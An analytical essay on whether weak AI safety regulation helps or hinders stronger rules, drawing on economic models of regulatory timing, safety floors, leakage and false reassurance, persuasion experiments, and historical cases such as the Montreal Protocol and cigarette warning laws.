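A regulator who adopts a costly rule may waste money that can't be recovered, but waiting may allow damage that can't be repaired. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, compares these risks in a model of pollution. A policy would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at a one-time cost of 2 billion dollars. Each ton is expected to do 20 dollars of damage a year while it remains, and 2 percent of the pollution disappears each year. In ten years, the government will learn whether the damage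 is 10 dollars or 30, which are equally likely.

Ending the emissions now would prevent damage with a present value of 2.5 billion dollars, at a discount rate of 4 percent a year. That exceeds the 2 billion cost, so the policy would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting ten years is slightly better. A government that waits will pay the 2 billion only if the damage turns out to be high, which saves 1.33 billion on average after discounting for the delay. On average, waiting also adds 0.82 billion of damage from ten more years of emissions, and 0.42 billion from later emissions, which continue if the damage turns out to be low. The saving exceeds the added damage by about 0.09 billion.

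| Case | Saved by waiting (billion dollars) | Damage added by waiting (billion dollars) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait, by 0.087 |
| Pollution disappears at 1 percent a year instead of 2 | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now, by 0.162 |
| Damage per ton will prove to be 0 or 40 dollars instead of 10 or 30 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait, by 0.506 |

When the pollution lasts longer, delay does more permanent damage and acting now is better. Greater uncertainty with the same average damage makes waiting more attractive. A government that acted now would be no more likely to regret it, but it would lose more if the damage turned out to be zero instead of 10 dollars. The model leaves out the possibility, important for AI, that a disaster during the ten-year wait could be too large for any later policy to make up for.

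The choice also depends on how much of the policy's cost a government could recover by repealing it. With Pindyck's main figures, acting now is the better choice if repeal after ten years would recover more than about three-quarters of the original cost.

The case for waiting is therefore stronger for some AI rules than for others. A ban or a slow licensing process could lead companies to move abroad or cancel data centers, and repealing the rule would not bring back the lost years. Reporting requirements are much less burdensome. Winter and Bullock estimate that under a rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to email the government every few months. If the reports turned out to be pointless, a later government could end the requirement with almost no loss.

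Some harms are also easier to reverse than others. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on computers the company controlled. A company cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, once they are published or stolen, because others can keep copies. This favors checking models for dangerous abilities before their weights become public. Ball and Rozenshtein would nevertheless stop states from hindering the release of open models, because researchers and businesses benefit from studying and adapting them.

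Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, apply the same idea to harm that results from failing to act. If a government limits pollution in a lake and later learns that the lake was never in danger, it can allow pollution again. If it doesn't limit pollution and the trout disappear, cleaning the water may not bring them back, because another species may have taken their place. The possibility of learning more later is therefore a reason to act early. The argument assumes that the government can lift the limit later, but it may not be able to if the rule creates a large new agency with its own supporters.

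*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a technology, such as generative AI, that raises productivity but may turn out to be disastrous. Some industries that already depend on it may be unable to stop using it. In the model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster if no disaster occurs. When the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. This supports limits on use, but the model does not show that an actual government would set them well, which is the question Demsetz would ask.

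### Who gets the information

Land-use models usually assume that information arrives whatever the government does, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". This assumption is doubtful for AI, because the companies building AI models learn the most about the dangers. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, point out that developers who disagree with regulators about how far a technology should go have little incentive to report their beliefs honestly. Outsiders know much less, and among experts and forecasters, the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of AI's extreme risks differ by a factor of about 100.

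A government that does nothing for five years might learn little except from accidents. A law that makes companies report their test results and safety incidents would help it learn faster, so the law can be worth passing even if it prevents little harm directly. This advantage of transparency laws is easy to miss in a comparison of yearly benefits.

Winter and Bullock base their strategy of *radical optionality* on this point. They assume a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also assume that nobody knows what the risks will be, that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments need years to prepare for it. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend heavily on preparing to regulate.

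In practice this means reporting and transparency requirements, independent audits, whistleblower protection, more testing by government experts, better security at AI companies, and higher pay to recruit staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little. Because the stakes are so high, they would pay for a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, as long as it did not hold back innovation. Taxpayers would bear most of the costs.

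Winter and Bullock consider the California and New York transparency laws "a second-best option" and would prefer one federal law. But they opposed the 2025 proposal to block state AI laws for ten years with almost nothing in their place, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. In the ten-year example, such a ban would give up the weak law's benefits without making the strong law more likely. They also think Congress would be unlikely to reverse the ban, so the country could lose its chance to respond to new dangers.

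Building capacity could also make regulation too likely. Officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them, and Winter and Bullock accept that no design can rule this out. They rely on oversight by elected politicians, and they leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use those to punish companies it dislikes. They cite a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to be abusing such powers against Anthropic. Most of the measures they propose would give officials information or expertise rather than new ways to punish companies.

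The strategy is weaker if dangerous AI gives little warning, because expert staff and good reporting help only if officials recognize the danger in time and then agree to act. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation alone may stop being enough.

One proposed partial solution is to pass rules now that take effect only when a specified condition is met. For example, a law could require a license for any model that can break into a well-defended computer network without help. Congress would then not have to agree on the danger during a crisis. But the condition would be a proxy for danger. If it were too easy to meet, the license would apply to harmless models, and if it were too hard, the law might take effect only after the damage was done.

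## Checking whether a weak rule would lower safety

A law that does harm every year is worth passing only if it makes a much better law more likely, so a legislator first has to find out whether a weak law would do harm. People usually worry that a weak law will achieve too little, and it is less obvious how a minimum safety requirement could make products less safe.

### A developer that leaves the work to someone else

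Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show one way this can happen. They model a developer, which builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist, which adapts the system to one use, such as medical screening. Safety is a single number that starts at zero. The game has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
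2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The developer raises safety to some level x.
4. The specialist raises it further, to a final level s.
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to s, and the companies split it.

Either company can drop out if it would lose money, and then neither earns anything. Their payoffs are

developer: δrs − c₀x²

specialist: (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − x)²

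where δ is the developer's share, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each company. Because the costs are squared, each further bit of safety costs more than the one before.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the specialist earns half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds, so it adds safety until the marginal cost reaches 0.5. It therefore adds 0.25, whatever the developer has done. The developer knows this, so it expects each unit of safety it adds to raise final safety by a full unit, and it also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

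Now suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.4 for the specialist and none for the developer. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to do all the work. That costs it 0.16 and earns it 0.2, so it stays in business with a payoff of 0.04. The developer gets 0.2 for no work, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore stops working on safety, and the product's safety ends up at 0.4 instead of 0.5.

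Without the floor, a developer that cuts its effort also lowers the product's safety and its own revenue, but the floor legally requires the specialist to make up most of the lost safety.

| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
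| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A developer that adds nothing earns half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 only if the floor is above 0.375. Floors between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore lower safety, by up to a quarter. Lower floors change nothing, and higher ones raise safety. But if a higher floor applies only to the specialist, the developer takes all the profit and leaves the specialist barely willing to take part. A light charge on the wrong products does little damage, but here a fairly weak floor lowers safety when a stricter one would raise it.

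Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist double safety and raise each company's payoff from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could not reach this result through a promise alone, because if the developer did its half, the specialist could add 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5 and earn 0.3125, leaving the developer with 0.125. The developer expects this, so it would not do its half. An enforced floor makes the promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

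### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove two theorems about the game with a single safety number and squared costs, where the two companies each get some of the revenue.

- **Backfiring:** some floor on the specialist alone, set below the level the product would reach without regulation, lowers safety.
- **Mutual gain:** some pair of floors, slightly above what the companies would do anyway, raises safety and leaves both companies better off.

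The first theorem holds because a developer that lowers safety to a floor just below the unregulated level loses almost no revenue and saves a good deal of effort. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot lower the product's safety, but it may be so strict that nobody makes the product.

The theorems show that harmful floors exist, but not that they are common or do much damage. With all the parameters still at 1, the worst floor lowers safety by 10 percent if the developer gets 20 percent of the revenue, and by about 39 percent if it gets 80 percent.

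The first theorem also takes the revenue split as given. In one example from Laufer and colleagues, the companies see a floor of 0.49 and then choose the split that maximizes their joint payoff. The developer ends up with about 88 percent of the revenue, and safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. When the companies bargain this way, only floors above about 0.44 lower safety, and the largest drop is about 12 percent.

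The researchers also ran 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies work on both performance and safety. Floors again backfired when they were slightly below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist. In a separate example with one developer and three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields, and adding a floor on the developer prevented this.

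This matters for laws that regulate particular uses of AI but not the developers of general models. A drafter can check whether the proposed floor is below what the regulated products already achieve, and whether developers currently do much of the safety work. If both are true, the simplest fix is to require developers to keep doing the safety work they already do. In the worked case, a developer floor of 0.25 is enough to stop a specialist floor of 0.4 from lowering safety.

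A drafter should repeat the check after the law passes. If safety work gets cheaper, a floor set above normal practice may be slightly below it a few years later, which is where the model predicts harm.

### A model in which weak rules do not backfire

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such effect. The model has one AI provider and several competing firms that use its system. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the losses from these accidents, including damage to their reputation, and the provider does not.

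The provider first chooses how much safety data to train on. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee, adds its own safety data and competes for customers. More safety data makes accidents rarer, though the provider's data is less relevant to each firm's work than the firm's own.

Two differences from the earlier game explain most of the disagreement. In Tsoy's model, each additional piece of safety data costs the same, so a firm adds to the provider's work until the total reaches the level the firm wants. A floor below that level leaves the total unchanged, because the firms were already making up for whatever the provider left out.

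The other difference is that the provider loses fee revenue when it supplies less safety. Suppose 20 firms each want 10 units of safety and can add units at a cost of 1 each. If the provider supplies 4 units, each firm adds 6. If the provider supplies 3, each firm adds 7, so the provider's system is worth 1 less to each firm. A provider whose fees capture half of that value loses 0.5 per firm, or 10 in total. A floor of 12 units would not change this loss, so it gives the provider no reason to cut back.

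In the game with a fixed split, by contrast, the floor of 0.4 reduced the specialist's payoff by almost 0.15 but did not reduce the developer's.

| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using the system | One specialist in the main game | Several competing firms |
| Cost of further safety work | Rises | Stays the same |
| When the companies agree on payment | Before the developer's safety work | After the provider's safety work |
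| Weak floor on the user alone | Can lower safety | Has no effect |

Neither model is based on data, so the choice between them depends on how AI companies charge. Developers that sell access at published prices do not renegotiate after every change in safety, so their pricing looks more like a fixed split. But their customers can often switch to a competitor, and a developer that fears losing them has a reason to keep working on safety. A drafter could ask companies that build on these systems whether they pay less or switch to a competitor when a system needs more safety work.

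In both models, a safety floor on the developer, the company at the top of the chain, never lowers the safety of the final product as long as the companies stay in business. Tsoy also finds that the developer often does less safety work than its customers would collectively like to pay for, because it bargains with each of them separately and is never fully paid for work that helps them all. In those cases, a moderate floor can raise the industry's profits as well as safety.

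Liability is a weaker tool in this model. If a law moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and nobody changes their safety work.

A rule that is too strict could also lower safety. Tsoy warns that an overly strict floor could lead firms to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market. The developer in the earlier worked case would also quit if it alone faced a floor above about 0.68. Its customers might then turn to a model that anyone can download and that no provider keeps improving, and Tsoy finds that total safety is generally lower when firms rely on such a model. A drafter can check for this risk by comparing the estimated cost of compliance with the provider's profit, and a rule that tightens in stages would give warning before anyone leaves.

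Tsoy's model assumes perfect enforcement and covers everyday errors such as toxic language and bad advice. It explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, which matters because the firms in the model want safety only to the extent that accidents cost them money. If someone used a company's product to start a pandemic, the company would pay for little of the harm, so its customers' demand for safety would probably be a poor guide to how much safety the world needs.

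The first model doesn't fit catastrophes well either, because it assumes that revenue rises with safety. If buyers paid nothing for protection against a catastrophe, and companies provided none, there would be no protection for a floor to reduce. But several AI companies do voluntary work on catastrophic risks, so a weak rule could still give them an excuse to do less. Neither model predicts whether that would happen for these risks.

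### Users who take more risk

The people a rule protects can also change their behavior in response to it. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the first American car-safety rules, which had required seat belts and other equipment from 1966, and concluded that they had not reduced deaths because safer cars had encouraged drivers to be less careful. As he recalls in Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, the study found that accidents became more common but less harmful, leaving the number of drivers killed about the same.

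Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, found Peltzman's conclusions unwarranted and his theory of driver behavior unsupported by data. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the equipment's protective effect was much larger.

The best test of whether seat belts make drivers careless is whether more pedestrians and cyclists die, since belts cannot protect them. Cohen and Einav ran this test on all the American states from 1983 to 1997 in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which can make belts look deadly in a simple comparison and had misled earlier researchers. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by using the laws to isolate the effect of wearing belts.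 They found that deaths inside cars fell, with no significant change in deaths outside them.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent. Most of the estimates again show no effect on deaths outside cars. But three of the four estimates that weight states by population show more such deaths after states strengthened an existing belt law. Some drivers may therefore have taken more risks, though not enough to cancel the benefit.

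Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* reports a much larger total, 613,501 lives saved in the United States by 2012. That estimate is weaker evidence on this question because the government starts from actual deaths and calculates how many more people would have died without the equipment. This method would not show whether the equipment had made drivers careless.

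The effect may be larger where people gain a lot from taking risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One racing from 1963 to 1973 and finds that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, leaving the number of casualties about the same. Racing drivers can use the extra safety to drive faster and win races, while commuters who do the same save only a few minutes.

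Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" but still expects people to offset some of any regulation's effect. That expectation is reasonable, so a drafter needs to know how large the offset would have to be to cancel a rule's benefit. Cohen and Einav cite laboratory evidence that belts prevent 40 to 50 percent of deaths among front-seat passengers in a crash. Crashes would therefore have to rise by about 67 to 100 percent to cancel the benefit to those passengers. Belts don't protect people outside the car, so any increase in crashes hurts them.

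The same calculation works for AI agents. If a law requires a monitoring system that stops 40 percent of an agent's harmful actions, total harm rises only if companies respond by giving their agents at least 67 percent more unsupervised work. Companies might well do so if they expect it to save a lot of money. A drafter can ask them beforehand how they would use agents once the monitor was in place.

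If the rule seems likely to lower safety, it can also limit the risky activity itself, as speed limits do alongside seat belt laws. For example, it could require human approval for particular actions, such as moving money or changing security settings, whatever the monitor reports.

### Activity that moves out of reach

A rule can also push an activity to places or products that it doesn't cover, which economists call *leakage*. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) predicts that AI companies will respond to regulation by shifting functions to other organizations or countries, passing risk to the companies and people who use their systems, and replacing regulated practices with less visible ones. It treats this as a normal response to competition.

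The size of the effect is easier to measure for plastic bags. In *Bag leakage*, Taylor used sales records from 546 retailers to study local bans on plastic carryout bags in California, according to Chicago Booth Review. The bans removed 40 million pounds of carryout bags a year, but people bought 12 million pounds more trash bags. Sales of small trash bags rose by 120 percent. Shoppers had been reusing 12 to 22 percent of their carryout bags as trash bags, and many now had to buy replacements.

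The University of Georgia's *Plastic bag bans may drive other bag sales* reports that a later study of California found similar increases. Sales of 4-gallon trash bags rose 55 to 75 percent and sales of 8-gallon bags rose 87 to 110 percent, while sales of 13-gallon kitchen bags hardly changed.

California's bans still reduced plastic use by about 28 million pounds. Extra trash bags offset about 30 percent of the plastic saved, so the bans would have backfired only if a pound of trash bags did more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a pound of carryout bags. In general, a rule backfires through leakage when the share of the saving that is offset, multiplied by how many times as harmful the substitute is, exceeds one.

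Chicago's first attempt went worse. According to the Cato Institute, the city banned plastic bags thinner than 2.25 mils (thousandths of an inch) in 2015 but did not restrict any other bags. Homonoff, Kao and colleagues (2022) found that stores got around the ban by giving out thicker plastic bags for free. In 2017 the city replaced the ban with a seven-cent tax on every disposable bag, paper or plastic. Use of disposable bags then fell sharply, and so did the overall harm they did to the environment. The tax was milder than the ban, but it covered all the substitutes and did more good.

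Before a rule is passed, its drafter can list the closest substitutes it doesn't cover and estimate how easily people could switch to each. The best evidence comes from places that already have a similar rule, as California's cities did for anyone planning a statewide ban. For an AI rule, the list might include distilled models, downloadable models from abroad, and systems that companies use only internally.

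A light duty on all of these, such as reporting serious incidents, creates much less incentive to switch than a heavy duty on one of them. Applying the rule to every model sold in a country, wherever the developer trained it, also removes most of the reason to move training abroad. The rule would not cover people who download a foreign model themselves, so a drafter who expects many such downloads should count them as leakage.

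### False reassurance

Some rules make people believe a danger has gone. In 1972 the FDA required protective caps on aspirin and some other drugs, to stop children from opening the bottles. Viscusi (1984), in *The Lulling Effect*, pointed out that parents might leave the caps off because they were hard to open, or keep the bottles within easier reach because they were supposedly "child proof".

Viscusi found no drop in poisonings from products with safety caps after the rule. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* attributes this partly to parents leaving the caps off. Poisonings from related products without safety caps rose, which Viscusi also linked to parents becoming less careful. If he is right, the rule did little for the products it covered and made the others more dangerous.

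The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) reached a much more favorable conclusion. In CPSC's *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993), its chairman said that child-resistant packaging may have saved about 700 children since the early 1970s. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* explains that the agency's staff allowed for the general decline in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much medicine people used.

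Both findings can be true, because Viscusi studied poisonings and the agency counted deaths. A cap that slows a child down might reduce how many pills the child swallows without preventing the poisoning. But the agency's estimate covers only aspirin and oral prescription medicines, so it leaves out any harm from the uncapped products. There is fairly good evidence that the caps caused some false reassurance, but only weak evidence that this outweighed their benefit.

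An AI rule could have the same effect if it produced something that looked like a seal of approval. For example, a hospital might stop checking a system's answers because its developer has passed an outside audit, even though the audit does not show that the system is safe for patients. The hospital might also become less careful with AI products that nobody has audited.

A drafter can test for this cheaply before the law takes effect by showing the proposed label or audit summary to likely buyers and asking what they think it guarantees and which checks they would drop. If they think it guarantees more than it does, the law can require the summary to state which uses the auditor tested and which it did not. Similarly, the agency's term "child-resistant" is more accurate than "child proof" because it doesn't imply complete protection.

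Better wording doesn't help if the protection annoys users so much that they turn it off. People may disable a safety filter that blocks many harmless requests, just as parents may leave off a safety cap that they struggle to open. A drafter should therefore also run trials to find out how often users disable the filter. The law could then limit wrongly blocked requests as well as missed dangerous ones.

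## Judging whether a weak rule leads to a stronger one or blocks it

A weak rule can do some good every year and still be a mistake if it keeps a much better rule from passing. In the ten-year example, q was the chance that a strong law later replaces a weak one. Nobody can look up q, but a drafter can still work out what the weak law would change, including whom it would employ, what officials would learn from it, which companies would profit, and how much voters would think still needed doing.

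### How a weak rule can prepare the way

Even a modest rule needs staff to enforce it, and they can later enforce a stricter one. American drug regulation developed this way. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mainly banned false labels. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. The FDA had no power to punish the company for selling an untested product. It could seize the bottles only because the company had called the drug an "elixir", a word reserved for medicines containing alcohol, and this one had none. The next year Congress required companies to give the agency evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The deaths probably did more than the 1906 law to persuade Congress, but without that law there would have been no inspectors to collect the bottles.

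A reporting duty also produces information that can change minds. Reports of a run of serious incidents may make a law that once looked excessive seem reasonable. The reports might also show that the danger is smaller than people feared, in which case the weak rule would make a strong one less likely, but for a good reason.

Companies' interests can change too. In *The Green Spiral*, Kelsey describes how an early environmental rule leads companies to invest in cleaner products. Some old producers adapt, new ones grow because the rule helps them, and those that lose from it shrink. This weakens opposition to the next rule, which shifts more investment toward cleaner products. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) applies the idea to clean energy, where a growing industry gives political support to more ambitious climate policy.

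An AI law could create similar winners, such as auditors, testing firms and makers of monitoring software. They would gain from more of this work but would have little reason to support a halt to training. The spiral leads to the ideal rule only if the winners would profit from that rule.

A weak rule can also change what politicians consider normal. Once large developers have to publish safety plans, requiring them to follow those plans is a smaller step than regulating them for the first time.

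### How a weak rule can get in the way

Voters may conclude that the legislature has dealt with the problem, much as parents may have trusted safety caps too much. A committee that has spent a year on an AI bill may be tired of the subject and not want to reopen it soon, and the groups that campaigned for the bill may have used up their money and favors.

Companies that have adapted to a weak rule may defend it. A large developer that has already hired compliance staff knows what the rule costs, and a new rule might cost more or help a rival. Slow rulemaking procedures often help these companies. *Sticky Regulations* (Nielson 2017) describes the dilemma for American agencies. Their procedures allow the public to take part and help ensure that a rule is worth its costs, but they also delay changes and sometimes prevent them, which legal scholars call "ossification". Ossification can also protect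 a rule, because a government that wants to weaken it has to go through the same procedures.

Preemption is the most direct obstacle to a stronger rule. It also removes evidence, because nobody can see how a stricter rule works if no state may try one. Unlike public complacency, preemption is written into the rule, so drafters can leave it out.

### What experiments show about public support

Salespeople have long used a trick called foot-in-the-door, asking for something small before asking for something large. In an experiment published in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked California homeowners to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. With no earlier request, 17 percent agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had already accepted a tiny sign about safe driving. If legislatures worked like this, passing a weak law would be a good first step toward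 a stronger one.

Later research was less encouraging. In 1983 Arthur Beaman and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covering fifteen years of such experiments. MichaelDickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its results as mixed and sometimes in the wrong direction. Another meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a small effect even in the best conditions, a correlation of 0.17. If half of all people agreed to the large request, this would mean that about 58 percent of those who had first heard the small request agreed, compared with 42 percent of the others. The technique worked only for requests that help other people. Ferguson (2024), in *Influences of past moral behavior*, likewise found that one good deed reliably led to another only in foot-in-the-door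 studies with requests of this kind.

The opposite technique, called door-in-the-face, is to ask for too much, accept the refusal and then ask for less. It worked about as well, with a correlation of 0.15, but only when the second request came soon after the first. This might help advocates who propose a ban and settle for audits in the same session, but probably not those who wait years to propose the audits.

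In six experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein told people about a carbon tax of 40 dollars a ton and a "nudge" under which power companies would enroll customers in renewable energy plans unless they opted out. Some participants could only accept or reject the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the later experiments, participants decided on the two policies one at a time, and the researchers varied which came first.

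| Experiment | Support for the tax when offered alone or first | Support when the nudge was also available or came first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people online, tax described mildly | 72% | 63% |
| The same 800, tax described as costly | 46% | 38% |
| 802 people online, green-energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| The same 802, unrelated retirement-savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
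| 1,208 people online, climate half | 61% | 43% |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Final online experiment | 70% | 60% |

The researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, so the rows that share participants compare separate groups. Three of the drops (the two in the 800-person experiment and the one in the last row) were not statistically significant on their own, but all the climate comparisons are in the same direction and the pooled effect is clear. The retirement-savings nudge did not change support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies. A savings nudge reduced support for raising social security taxes from 59 to 41 percent, so the effect is not limited to climate.

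Participants generally thought the nudge would cut pollution at least as much as the tax, although it would do far less. When the researchers told one group in the last experiment how small the nudge's effect would be, support for the tax returned to 72 percent, and the nudge remained about as popular as before. Telling people that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes restored support for the tax about as well. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

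*Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of whether doing one green thing makes people more or less willing to do another. Support for policies fell by only 0.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the nudge experiments. The two results are compatible because most people do not see recycling a bottle as an alternative to a carbon tax, but they may well see a nudge that way. A weak law is more like the nudge, so the 0.30 drop is probably the better guide to how it affects support for a stronger law while both are under discussion.

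Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, thinks sponsors of small measures can usually avoid weakening support for larger ones. Raimi advises them to choose measures that achieve something and resemble the larger policy, be honest about how much the measures achieve, and present them as steps toward the same goal. Appeals to saving money can reduce support for climate policy, while appeals to the environment can increase it. For an AI law, this suggests describing an incident-reporting duty as a way to find out which further rules are needed rather than as the answer to AI risk.

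### What surveys miss about legislatures

Participants in these experiments chose between hypothetical policies within minutes, whereas a legislature might return to a subject after five years. By then the weak law would have had effects that a short survey cannot include, such as a trained agency, a record of accidents and an industry that has adapted. The experiments provide little evidence about q over such a period. They are more useful for judging whether a weak bill will draw votes away from a strong one considered at the same time.

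Even then, legislators' votes depend on more than public support, since they also hear from companies, donors and party leaders. Experience does not seem to protect people from the effect, as the results for the policy school's graduates suggest, because more than half of them had held jobs that involved public policy. The size of the drop matters most when support is near a majority. In the experiment with 1,208 people, support fell from 61 percent to 43 percent, which would lose a referendum.

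Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues surveyed 1,511 Swiss voters for *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (2023), starting days before a national referendum in June 2021. Each voter rated pairs of climate packages from 1 to 5, with the carbon taxes in each package chosen at random. Voters also said whether earlier policies that reward climate-friendly behavior, such as subsidies, had influenced them personally. Among those who said these policies had not influenced them, average support fell from 3.04 to 2.66 as the proposed tax on petrol rose from zero to 0.56 francs a liter. Among those who said the policies had, it fell only from 3.16 to 3.09.

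Voters who feel that earlier policies worked for them may therefore accept a stricter one more easily. But the researchers did not assign anyone to receive subsidies, and people who already cared about the climate may have been more likely both to use them and to accept taxes. Montfort and colleagues doubt this explanation because the link was strongest among right-leaning voters. That is somewhat reassuring, but right-leaning voters who use climate subsidies may be unusual in other ways. Overall, living near more electric-car charging stations made no difference to support for the packages.

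In the actual vote, 51.6 percent rejected the proposed law, which would have put a carbon price on motor fuel, even though the country had subsidized renewable energy since 2009. Two years later, 59.1 percent approved a law based on subsidies. Starting with subsidies had made further subsidies popular, but by 2023 it had not yet won a majority for a carbon price on motor fuel.

### Three weak rules and what followed

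The Montreal Protocol began as a partial measure against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The 1987 text, published in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), froze consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at the 1986 level from July 1989. Countries then had to cut consumption to 80 percent of that level by mid-1993 and to 50 percent by mid-1998. Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years. For halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, the protocol required only a freeze.

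Governments soon tightened the treaty, according to EPA's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*. In London in 1990, they agreed that developed countries would stop using CFCs and halons by 2000. The London text, reprinted by the Marine Mammal Commission, also committed them to meet again in 1992 with the aim of speeding up the phase-out. In Copenhagen that year, they moved the date to 1996, more than two years before the original treaty would have required even a 50% cut. Later meetings added chemicals and brought deadlines forward, and the latest change in EPA's account was in 2007. World production of the controlled chemicals fell from more than 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 tonnes by the end of 2010, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

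The treaty was only one cause. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and the evidence against CFCs grew stronger just after governments signed. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Falkner (2005) notes that because leading chemical companies played a constructive role, many people see business support as key to environmental treaties. Progress was slower where users resisted. American industry fought for exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, and the United States kept using it after the 2005 deadline for developed countries.

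**The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965** replaced a stronger rule before it could take effect. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. That June the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, issued a rule requiring both packs and advertisements to warn that smoking could cause death from cancer. Congress instead required a warning only on packs, with the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The Act barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs and, until July 1, 1969, from requiring warnings in advertisements.

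The expiry date mattered. As it approached, the agency that regulates broadcasting proposed to ban cigarette commercials, the FTC revived its own plans, and the California Senate passed a bill against cigarette advertising. Congress then banned the commercials starting in January 1971 and strengthened the wording on packs. It also barred the states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds, this time with no end date. Rotating warnings that named lung cancer did not appear until 1985, two decades after the FTC had tried to require packs to mention cancer.

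The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 looked much stronger because it gave the Environmental Protection Agency power to restrict or ban dangerous chemicals. But about 62,000 chemicals already on the market could stay there without testing, and the agency had to show that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order safety tests. To restrict a chemical, it also had to choose the "least burdensome" adequate measure.

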